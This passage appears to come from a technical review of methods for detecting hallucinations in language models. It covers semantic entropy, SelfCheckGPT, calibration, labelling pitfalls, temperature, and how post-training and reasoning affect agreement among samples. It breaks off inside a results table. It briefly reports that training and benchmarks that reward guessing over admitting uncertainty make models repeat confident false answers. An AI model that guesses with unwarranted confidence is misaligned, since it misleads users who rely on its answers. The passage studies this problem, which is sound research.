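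In their experiments, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 at ranking questions by divergence on TriviaQA, depending on the model, but only 0.52 to 0.67 on two datasets where questions can have several right answers. Guessing would score 0.5. The problem is probably smaller than these results suggest for someone who only wants to know whether a statement is true. A model that always answers "oxygen" is right every time, but its divergence is very large because it never mentions heat or fuel.

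### Answers that differ in precision

False alarms also occur on questions with one right answer. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model's main answer was 1 October 1998, and the reference answer was 1998. Of the three samples they print, two gave the full date and one gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the two-way entailment rule put them in separate clusters and the method flagged a correct answer. For those three samples, the semantic entropy is 0.64 nats, the same as if the year-only sample had said 1997.

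The looser rule that Farquhar's group used for its biographies would remove this false alarm, because it requires entailment in only one direction. But a vague answer can then put two contradictory answers in the same cluster. Suppose three samples give someone's birthplace as Austria, Vienna and Salzburg. If "Austria" comes first and the program compares each new answer only with the first member of the cluster, all three end up together and the entropy is zero. Li and Du avoid an all-or-nothing choice by using graded similarities, but they still have to give some weight to a missing day or month.

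SelfCheckGPT checks whether a sample supports the sentence, but not the reverse. A sample that gives the date as "1 October 1998" supports a sentence that gives only "1998", but a sample that gives only the year does not support a sentence that gives the full date. A precise sentence therefore tends to look more suspect than a vague one, even when both are true.

### Facts that a sample leaves out

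A true detail can be missing from most samples because a short biography has room for only some of the facts. Suppose the passage about the chemist correctly says that she won a school prize for botany. Four of twenty samples mention the prize and sixteen don't. The prompt version of SelfCheckGPT counts each "no" to whether a sample supports the sentence as 1, so the sentence scores 16/20, or 0.8. It would get the same score if those sixteen samples had said that she never won a prize.

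The entailment version treats a silent sample differently, because its formula leaves out the neutral label. Suppose that the classifier gives a sample raw scores of 5 for neutral, 0 for contradiction and −1 for entailment. Over all three labels, the probability of neutral is 99 per cent. The formula uses only the other two:

P(contradiction) = exp(0) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)) = 1 / 1.37 = 0.73

Swapping the contradiction and entailment scores would give 0.27. A sample that doesn't mention the claim therefore counts for or against it because of a small difference between two labels to which the classifier gives almost no probability. The simple method that Bouchard and colleagues favour keeps the neutral label and uses the probability of entailment as the score. This removes the arbitrariness, but the probability of entailment for this sample is close to zero, so the omission still counts against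 the claim.

Omissions are some evidence of falsehood, because other samples probably leave out invented details more often than true ones. Suppose a true detail appears in 30 per cent of samples and an invented one in 5 per cent. A sample without the detail is then about 1.4 times (0.95/0.70) as likely if the detail is false than if it is true, while a sample with the detail is 6 times (0.30/0.05) as likely if it is true. An omission is therefore only weak evidence, but the prompt version counts it as heavily as a contradiction. Counting omissions may partly explain why that version did better than the entailment version at finding GPT-3's outright inventions, which other samples would rarely mention.

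Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, show how many false alarms can result from treating a statement as false because the comparison text does not support it. They used a short reference answer as the comparison text, not a set of samples. Three small open models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator judged 499 of the 900 answers to be correct. A classifier that flagged any answer the reference did not entail made 468 false alarms and missed 6 errors. GPT-5.4 made 381 false alarms and missed 4 errors when told to treat unsupported content as hallucination. When told to look for contradictions and false details, it made 76 false alarms and missed 47 errors.

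### Errors in the comparison

The same instructions can produce very different results with different judges. When told to treat unsupported content as hallucination, Claude Opus 4.7 made 84 false alarms and GPT-5.4 made 381 on the same answers. Because both were frontier models, Valjakka and colleagues conclude that results depend on how a judge interprets ambiguous instructions by default, as well as on its ability. Llama-3-8B, a weaker judge, passed a test on simple cases but missed 117 of the 153 wrong answers from one model, even with the instructions that worked best for most judges.

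Wrong comparisons do more harm to semantic entropy than to SelfCheckGPT. Suppose the comparing model wrongly rejects 5 per cent of matching pairs. In SelfCheckGPT, a sentence that all the samples support then scores 0.05 on average instead of 0, which hardly matters. In semantic entropy, if ten answers all mean the same, the program needs nine correct matches in a row to put them in one cluster. The chance of that is 0.95 to the ninth power, or 0.63, so in more than a third of such cases at least one answer lands outside the main cluster. A single misplaced answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats.

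These figures assume the mistakes are independent. If the comparing model misinterprets the sentence being checked, it may make the same mistake with every sample, so a true sentence can score close to 1.

A comparing model might also judge from what it learned in training instead of from the sample. Suppose it has learned that the chemist was born in 1914, while the passage and the sample both give 1912. The sample supports the passage, but the model may still answer "no". This could sometimes be useful, since a model that has learned the right year could catch an error that every sample repeats, but the score would no longer measure agreement. In the test by Manakul and colleagues, GPT-3 and ChatGPT disagreed on 18 per cent of pairs, which could include both misreadings and answers from memory. A more direct test would be to change facts in the samples and check whether the model's answers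 follow the changed text.

### Facts the model gives only some of the time

Sometimes the question is clear and the comparison is correct, but the model gives the right answer in only some of the samples, as in the sotorasib example. If it gives the right answer with a probability of 0.7, that answer scores about 0.3. A better comparison method can't change this score because the samples really do disagree. The flagged statement is correct, but the flag still reflects the model's unreliability on this question, since it would have answered wrongly three times in ten.

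Lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more, but it increases agreement on a false answer with a probability of 0.7 just as much as on a true answer with the same probability.

Correct statements of rarely mentioned facts probably fail the check most often. Tomov and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were closer to the reference when the question's key words and the answers appeared together more often in Wikipedia. This suggests that a model learns a fact by degrees, with no sharp line between knowing and not knowing it.

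### Choosing a cut-off

To see what a stricter cut-off costs, suppose that a text makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true and 30 false, and the check compares each claim with ten samples. With invented but plausible numbers, three possible cut-offs might give these results:

| Flag a claim if at least | False alarms | Missed errors | Share of passed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample disagrees | 30 | 6 | 87% |
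| 3 samples disagree | 15 | 10 | 85% |
| 6 samples disagree | 5 | 18 | 78% |

Tightening the cut-off from three samples to one catches four more errors but adds fifteen false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 3.75 times as bad as a false alarm. A reader who can quickly look up the flagged claims might accept the extra false alarms, but a program that deletes every flagged claim would remove 30 true claims along with 24 false ones. Six errors pass even the strictest cut-off because all ten samples repeat them.

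A better way of comparing answers can reduce false alarms without this trade-off. For example, if ten of the 30 false alarms came from differences in precision, a program that recognised such answers as compatible could remove those ten without necessarily missing more errors.

### When the labels are wrong

To count false alarms and missed errors, researchers need to know which answers are true, and they often have a program label them. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Farquhar's group asked which European country has fado as its national music. The reference answer is "Portugal", and one sample was "Fado is the national music of Portugal". One of the sample's seven words matches, so its precision is 1/7, its recall is 1, and its combined score is 0.25. Many studies label answers below 0.3 or 0.5 as wrong.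 If all the samples give this correct answer and the check passes it, such a study wrongly counts a missed error.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-scored several detectors using labels from GPT-4o-mini instead of ROUGE-L. Three people first judged 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two labelling methods disagreed. They agreed with 40 per cent of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels and 74 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. The table gives some of the resulting AUROCs. Perplexity is a grey-box score based on the average token probability of a single answer.

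| Detector | Model and questions | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Mistral 7B, Google searches | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Perplexity | Mistral 7B, Google searches | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B, trivia | 0.733 | 0.789 |

Better labels can raise a score because random label errors hide a detector's real ability. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for the effect when each label is wrong with probability p:

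measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

If one label in ten is wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.74. This assumes that right and wrong answers are equally common, and the drop is larger if they aren't.

Better labels can also lower a detector's score if the old labels and the detector shared a bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) traces one such bias to answer length. Word-overlap labels too often mark long answers as wrong. Some detectors also rate long answers as less reliable, because every extra token lowers an answer's probability. The detector's score then rises because its errors match those in the labels. Under word-overlap labels, answer length alone was competitive with real detectors, but it ranked last when language models did the labelling. The language models' labels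 also agreed best with human judgements of 450 answers.

The choice of labels affects which detector appears best. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 methods and counted how often each one came in the top three. Perplexity did so in 13 per cent of comparisons with labels averaged over several language-model judges, and in 44 per cent with the labelling most favourable to it. A length-adjusted version of semantic entropy gained less, rising from 56 to 67 per cent.

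Language-model judges can also introduce bias. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that detectors built on language models look better than they are when language models also made the test labels. Valjakka's group adds that a judge asked only whether an answer matches the reference may reject true details that the reference lacks, and says the GPT-4 labels behind Farquhar's question-answering results came from this kind of judge. Farquhar's group did compare its labels with human judgements. Valjakka's group recommends this for any automatic labels, provided that the people judge whether the answer is true and not just whether the reference supports it.

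## When agreement among samples indicates a correct answer

When ten samples all give the same year of birth, the probability that the year is right depends on the model, even if the question has one right answer and the program comparing the samples makes no mistakes. Two models can produce equally consistent samples and be right at very different rates.

### What repeated samples measure

Repeated samples estimate a model's probabilities for the possible answers. The true answer does not affect which samples appear, because sampling uses only those probabilities and random numbers.

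A model might answer two questions with two possible answers each, giving a probability of 0.9 to the right answer on one and to the wrong answer on the other. Ten samples are as likely to split nine to one on the first question as on the second. Any score that depends only on the split, including semantic entropy, therefore has the same distribution on both, and its AUROC for telling such questions apart is 0.5. Drawing a thousand samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.9. To separate the two questions, a check has to use something besides the split, such as a second model that has learned the fact.

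Drawing more samples makes a wrong answer less likely to appear in all of them. If that wrong answer has probability p on each draw, it appears in all N samples with probability p^N.

| Probability of the answer | In all 5 samples | In all 10 samples | In all 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8% | 0.6% | almost never |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% | almost never |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 61% |

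If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, ten samples will almost always include a different answer, but a wrong answer with probability 0.99 will usually be unanimous even across fifty. Requiring unanimity across more samples also rejects more right answers. When the right answer has a probability of 0.95, the chance that all samples agree on it falls from 60 per cent with ten samples to 8 per cent with fifty.

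The model's probability of giving an answer also remains somewhat uncertain when every sample agrees. An answer with a probability of 0.74 appears in all ten samples about 5 per cent of the time. With fifty samples, an answer needs a probability of 0.94 to be unanimous that often.

### How calibration connects agreement with truth

Agreement among samples is evidence of truth to the extent that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Across all the questions where a calibrated model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.7, that answer is right 70 per cent of the time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call this semantic calibration when the probability of an answer is the sum over all the ways of wording it.

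Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and give every leading answer a probability of 0.95. One is calibrated and gets 95 right, while the other is overconfident and gets 60 right. With ten samples per question, both models are unanimous on about 60 questions, so the pattern of agreement doesn't distinguish them. About 57 of the calibrated model's unanimous answers are right and 3 are wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent. The overconfident model's unanimous answers include about 36 right and 24 wrong, an error rate of 40 per cent.

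Calibration describes a group of questions, so even a calibrated model will repeat some wrong answers in every sample. Calibration also doesn't guarantee that agreement is useful. A model that gave every leading answer a probability of 0.5 and was right half the time would be calibrated, but its samples would agree no more often on the questions it got right. For a consistency check to work well, the model's probabilities have to differ from question to question as well as match its accuracy.

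### Why next-word training can produce calibration

A language model starts as a base model, which developers train only to predict the next token of existing text. This training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that followed. The loss penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues use the example of a model that gives its leading answer 0.7 on a group of questions but is right on only 60 per cent of them. Assume for simplicity that each question has just two possible answers. The average loss is then

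−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered the 0.7 to 0.6 on all these questions, the loss would be

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.673

The model can make this improvement without learning new facts, by detecting when it assigns a probability of 0.7 and lowering it. Nakkiran's group prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training has already made the adjustments that are easy to learn. This is plausible, but they have proved only weaker versions of it.

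Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simpler version of the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider scaling the probability of every statement whose probability exceeds some threshold by the same factor. As the factor changes, the loss changes at a rate equal to the difference between how often real text and the model's own text fall above the threshold. If the two differ, adjusting the factor slightly in the right direction lowers the loss, so training should close the gap. This establishes calibration at only one threshold, which is weaker than confidence matching accuracy at every level.

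The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict its own answer before writing it. To make "Paris" less likely, a model has to change the probability of its first token, so it must estimate which answer each opening will lead to. That is easy for the capital of France but hard for a long calculation. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of a model's final answers to school arithmetic problems. Models tended to be better calibrated when the add-on predicted this distribution more accurately. The test doesn't require knowing the right answers.

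They also measured calibration directly on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. They drew fifty samples per question at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt, and tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style. Nearly all the base models, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated.

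Self-consistency checks assume that a model's wrong answers will usually differ between samples. Guessed birthdays support this assumption for one important kind of error, where the model can't work out a missing fact from anything else in its training text. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three wrong dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. A calibrated model with no information about a person's birthday would have to spread its probability evenly over the whole year, so two samples would agree about once in 365 times.

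A calibrated model also has to make errors of this kind. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an early form of this result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. These are the errors repeated sampling is best suited to catch.

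Next-word training calibrates a model to its training text, which can be wrong. Nakkiran's group expect their calibration result to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because the right answers there differ from what people usually write.

### What temperature does to the signal

The argument from training applies to samples drawn at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 turns an 80/20 split between two one-token answers into about 94/6.

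Suppose a model is choosing between two possible answers to each question, and at temperature 1 it gives its leading answer in 80 per cent of samples. If the model is calibrated at that temperature, the leading answer is right 80 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 does not change how often that answer is right, but it raises the answer's share of samples to 94 per cent, and the chance that ten samples all give it from 11 to 55 per cent. An agreement cut-off chosen at one temperature therefore corresponds to a different chance of being correct at another.

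If each question has two possible one-token answers, this change doesn't alter the ranking of questions, because an answer with probability 0.95 at temperature 1 stays more probable than one with probability 0.8 at any temperature above zero. But a small number of samples may no longer show the difference. At temperature 1, ten samples all agree 60 per cent of the time for the first answer and 11 per cent of the time for the second. At temperature 0.25, both figures exceed 95 per cent.

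When answers are more than one token long, lowering the temperature can change which answer is most common. Suppose that a model can begin the right answer with either of two tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, and the wrong answer with only one token, with a probability of 0.4. At temperature 1, the right answer appears in 60 per cent of samples. This falls to 53 per cent at 0.5 and 39 per cent at 0.25. At zero, the model always gives the wrong answer, because that answer's first token is the most probable.

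Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied again, but also makes unlikely tokens more common throughout the text. Samples may then disagree because of errors the model would rarely make at temperature 1.

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Under a common rule called top-p, the program keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and drops the rest. If one token has a probability of 0.92, it is the only one kept, so an answer that would have differed in about 8 of 100 samples is the same in all of them. Like a low temperature, this produces agreement without making the answers more accurate.

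### What post-training changes

People usually use assistants, which developers make by post-training a base model. One stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-word training on examples of good answers. Later stages usually reward the model for responses that people prefer or that a program can verify. These later stages no longer minimise the cross-entropy loss, so the argument for calibration doesn't cover them.

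Rewarding correct answers can make a model's samples agree. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and training awards one point for each correct answer. Over many such questions, sampling in those proportions scores an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while always giving the first answer scores 0.6. The reward therefore favours moving all the probability to the first answer. This makes the model more accurate and its samples unanimous, but 40 per cent of the unanimous answers are wrong.

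Kalai and colleagues add that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits uncertainty. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism and concludes that calibration suffers because developers generally don't measure it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another proposed cause, "preference collapse", in which training on human preferences leads a model to ignore alternative answers that may be correct.

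The measurements mostly fit this account. Kalai's group reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model is well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning is not. Nakkiran's group compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses), was much worse. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning can reverse the damage. In its experiments, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.034, compared with 0.135 for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

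In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted confident errors, the kind that matter most for a consistency check. They put 22,267 factual questions to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. They defined a confident error as a wrong answer whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The base models made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the tuned versions made between 560 and 2,061.

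The exact ratios are uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rose from 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) in one set of results and from 92 to 924 (10-fold) in another. Part of the rise comes from the chat format normally used with the tuned models. Without that format, three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so most of the evidence points to the training itself.

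When Huang's group drew ten more samples for each confident error, the tuned models repeated the same false name in 68.4 per cent of cases. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models but 0.51 on the tuned ones, which is close to chance. The sampling settings probably contributed. Huang's group used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, so any token with a probability of 0.9 or more was always chosen, and they had selected these errors for their high token probabilities. Farquhar's group also tested post-trained models, but sampled at temperature 1, and found a mean AUROC of 0.79. Post-training can therefore make the check useless on some models and settings, but not on all.

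Huang and colleagues attribute the increase in confident errors to the mathematics of preference training. Direct preference optimisation always gives a model some reward for widening the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, even when the model has learned nothing about the fact in question. To test this explanation, they trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same preference data, with and without a cap on the gap. After eight passes, the cap reduced confident errors from 2,409 to 1,559, but after a single pass it reduced them by only 2.4 per cent. An unlimited gap may therefore explain the effects of prolonged training better than it explains the large increase seen in models that companies have released.

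### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which affects token probabilities and agreement among samples differently. Once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the final answer mostly repeats it, so the answer's tokens have high probabilities whether or not the conclusion is right. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) reports this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gives a length as 3 inches instead of 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning proceeds.

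Welch and colleagues drew ten samples per question on four datasets. They found that reasoning made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but agreement among samples stayed reliable and often improved. Agreement can avoid this problem because each sample contains its own chain of reasoning and may reach a different conclusion.

Nakkiran's group found that when base models reasoned through mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others, so agreement understated the models' accuracy. A consistency check would flag many of such a model's correct answers as errors. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on school arithmetic, but they were overconfident on harder, competition-style problems.

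Comparisons between reasoning models and others are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in size and training too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this by using two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning a user can switch on or off. He drew eight samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched:

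chance of a match = sum over wrong answers of n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The chance that two wrong samples picked at random give the same answer is the sum of n(n − 1) over all the wrong answers, divided by N(N − 1), where N is the number of wrong samples and n is the number that give a particular wrong answer. If six samples are wrong, with four giving one answer and two giving another, the chance is (12 + 2) / 30, or about 0.47.

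With reasoning on, this chance was higher for both models on all five sets of problems. On MATH-500, a collection of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from harder problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where each setting produced at least two wrong answers. One set had too few such problems for the larger model, but the chance of a match rose in all nine remaining comparisons. Several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but their consistent direction is convincing for these two models.

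With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right also fell, from 37 per cent to 14 per cent on average. A reader who checks a reasoning model by resampling would therefore meet fewer false answers, but the samples would be more likely to agree on each one. Althoubi measured the effect on majority voting rather than on error detection, so his results don't show which change matters more for such a reader.

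Other evidence suggests that reasoning increases confidence in wrong answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on verifiable answers makes models more overconfident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examines questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised calibration error on these questions by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for a Claude model.

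### An audit of agreement on hard questions

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement as a measure of confidence on a larger scale. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students ran the nano, mini and full versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two sets of difficult questions. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME is a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For each question and setting, a student drew 50 samples at temperature 1, for a total of 265,000 samples on 394 different questions.

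Ding defined agreement as the share of the fifty samples that gave the most common answer, and compared it with whether that answer was right. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The correlation is 0 if agreement and correctness are unrelated. It can't reach 1 because correctness is only yes or no, and its maximum is about 0.87 if half the answers are right. Ignoring ties, the lowest and highest correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.62 and 0.87.

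The table gives the main results on GPQA. "Step by step" means that the prompt asked the model to reason before answering.

| Model and prompt | Average agreement | Most common answer right | Answers with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 0.80 | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.26 |
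| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct (compared with the full model) | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

When at least 80 per cent of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. The model's error rate over all questions was 52 per cent, so high agreement was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. About 65 per cent of its answers with lower agreement were wrong, calculated from the figures in the table. When the mini model reasoned step by step, its error rate was 28 per cent with high agreement and about 62 per cent without it.

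The difference between 48 and 28 per cent reflects changes in both the model and the prompt. With direct answers, the mini model was wrong on 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers to the questions both models answered. In a separate comparison, step-by-step reasoning lowered the mini model's error rate on high-agreement answers from 39 to 28 per cent. Reasoning clearly made individual samples more accurate, but the improvement in the correlation was borderline.

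On AIME, agreement was again less informative for the full model than for the mini model, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.52. Both had an average agreement of 0.46, but the full model's most common answer was right only 17 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for mini.

Many of the confident errors persisted across different prompts. On 28 per cent of the GPQA questions, every student who ran the full GPT-4.1 with their own prompts got a wrong answer with high agreement among samples. Faulty questions may explain some of these errors, because Ding found a few that seemed ambiguous or had a doubtful answer key.

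Multiple choice can also create agreement that has little to do with the content of an answer. A model that tends to avoid option D will do so in every sample. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and the full model's fell from 46 to 39. The mini model's most common answer kept the same content across the different orders on only 35 per cent of the questions, and the full model's on 56 per cent. With 48 questions these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some of the agreement on GPQA depended on the position of the options. With four options, agreement also can't fall below 25 per cent, whereas it can fall much lower on an open question.

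The student data are also weak because nobody recorded which version of each model the students used, and classmates may have shared code. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 GPQA questions, with recorded versions and twenty samples per question for each model. The full model's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (0.89 against 0.82), although both models got 48 per cent of the questions right. The differences in calibration and correlation were in the same direction but too small to be conclusive with so few questions.

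GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and the main study didn't include models trained to reason. A smaller test used three newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions and no control over temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average agreement, at 0.94, but 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Again, the model with the highest agreement was not the most accurate when its samples agreed. Error rates also differed between model families, so a rate measured on GPT-4.1 can't be assumed to hold for another model.

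Agreement still predicted correctness at least as well as the alternatives. On fifty GPQA questions, its correlation with correctness was 0.31 for the mini model, compared with 0.21 for the model's own confidence rating and 0.19 for the probability it assigned to its answer being true. With so few questions, the three true correlations could easily be equal. Agreement also saved computation, since a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used 60 per cent fewer samples and was right equally often.

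Ding also tried passing questions to a larger model when agreement was low. This got at most 36 per cent of the questions right, compared with 40 per cent when every question went to the mini model.

### What a detector can learn from true statements

The samples alone can't show whether a model is more like GPT-4.1 or its mini version in this respect; that requires comparing a set of its answers with the truth. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about what information a detector needs to recognise errors.

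The formal setup has a list of possible worlds, each of which makes some statements true and the rest false. One of these worlds is real, but the detector isn't told which. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model can produce any given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the model ever produces a falsehood. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

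Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed in this setting exactly when a learner could work out from the same true statements which world is real. Earlier work in learning theory had shown that learners cannot do this for most collections of worlds.

A street with numbered houses shows the difficulty. The street may go on forever, or it may end at number 1, 2, 3 or any later number. A language model generates the claim that there is a house at every number, which is true only if the street never ends. The detector repeatedly receives the statement "there is a house at number 1". To be right if the street ends there, it must eventually reject the model's claim. Once it does, it starts receiving statements about number 2, and must eventually reject the claim again to be right if the street ends at 2. If this continues forever, the street is endless and the claim is true, but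 the detector has kept rejecting it.

A single statement marked as false, such as "there is a house at number 12", would settle the matter. Karbasi and colleagues prove that, given correctly labelled examples of both true and false statements, detecting falsehoods is possible for any countable collection of possible worlds. The detector checks whether the model can produce any of the statements marked false so far. If the model produces falsehoods, one of them will eventually appear among those statements.

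The theorem doesn't rule out agreement among samples as a useful signal, because it addresses a different problem. In the theorem, a model either can or can't produce a statement, with no probabilities, so nothing corresponds to agreement. It also has no questions or prompts. The detector must judge the model as a whole and be right in every possible world, whereas someone using SelfCheckGPT wants to know whether one sentence is probably true. Calibration explains how agreement can be useful for this.

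To learn how often a model's high-agreement answers are wrong, someone has to check a sample of them against a reliable source. If 28 out of 100 such answers are wrong, the true rate probably lies between about 19 and 37 per cent. That estimate holds only for the same model, sampling settings and kind of question. New checks can then run without outside sources, but interpreting their scores still depends on the answers that were checked earlier.

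## How often models repeat the same wrong answer

A consistency check passes every error that a model repeats in all its samples, so the share of such errors limits what the check can achieve. Ding measured a different quantity, the error rate among high-agreement answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its samples agree on 80 of them. If 8 of those 80 answers and 12 of the other 20 are wrong, then 10 per cent of the high-agreement answers are wrong, but 40 per cent of the model's errors have high agreement. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer that has passed needs the first figure, and someone deciding whether the check is worth running needs both.

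### Counting errors that never vary

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in models of different sizes. They classed a wrong answer given at temperature zero as self-consistent if fifteen further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, all matched it in meaning. They checked for matches with the two-way entailment test from semantic entropy and classed all other errors as inconsistent.

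The low temperature makes an error more likely to count as consistent. If a one-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.1, the wrong answer appears in all fifteen samples 21 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 83 per cent of the time at 0.5. Classifier mistakes have the opposite effect, because wrongly separating one pair of wordings is enough to make a repeated error look inconsistent.

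Tan's group tested nine post-trained models, five from the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and four from the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion). The questions came from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a collection of science questions. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers against the reference answers, and the researchers discarded refusals. Human reviewers checked 300 of the grades and disagreed with one.

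Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues present these counts as charts and emphasize the direction of the trend rather than exact ratios.

The total number of repeated errors can stay the same across model sizes while the errors themselves change. A larger model may correct some errors that a smaller one repeated, and begin to repeat others where the smaller one's answers varied. If a small model gives a wrong answer in 60 per cent of samples and a larger one gives it in 99 per cent, it counts as a repeated error only for the larger model.

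Faulty reference answers could also keep up the total number of self-consistent errors. A model that has learned the right answer will give it in every sample, and if the reference is wrong, the grader will record one of these errors. Larger models know more, so this would happen to them more often. The review of 300 grades shows that the grader was reliable, but not necessarily that the reference answers were right.

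### How detectors perform on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues then tested whether other kinds of detector could find the errors that repeated sampling misses. They built two test sets for each combination of four models and two question collections. The errors in one set were all self-consistent and those in the other were all inconsistent, with equal numbers of errors and of right answers in each. Any gap in AUROC between the two sets therefore reflects the kind of error, not the amount of data.

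The study compared semantic entropy, computed from ten samples at temperature 0.5, with three detectors that don't use repeated samples. Token probability is the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. For self-judgement, the model sees the question with its own answer and chooses "true" or "false", and the score is the probability it gives to "true". A probe is a small neural network that reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer and must be trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

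The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, followed by averages over all eight combinations of model and question collection.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, inconsistent errors | Llama-3.1-8B, self-consistent errors | Average, inconsistent errors | Average, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
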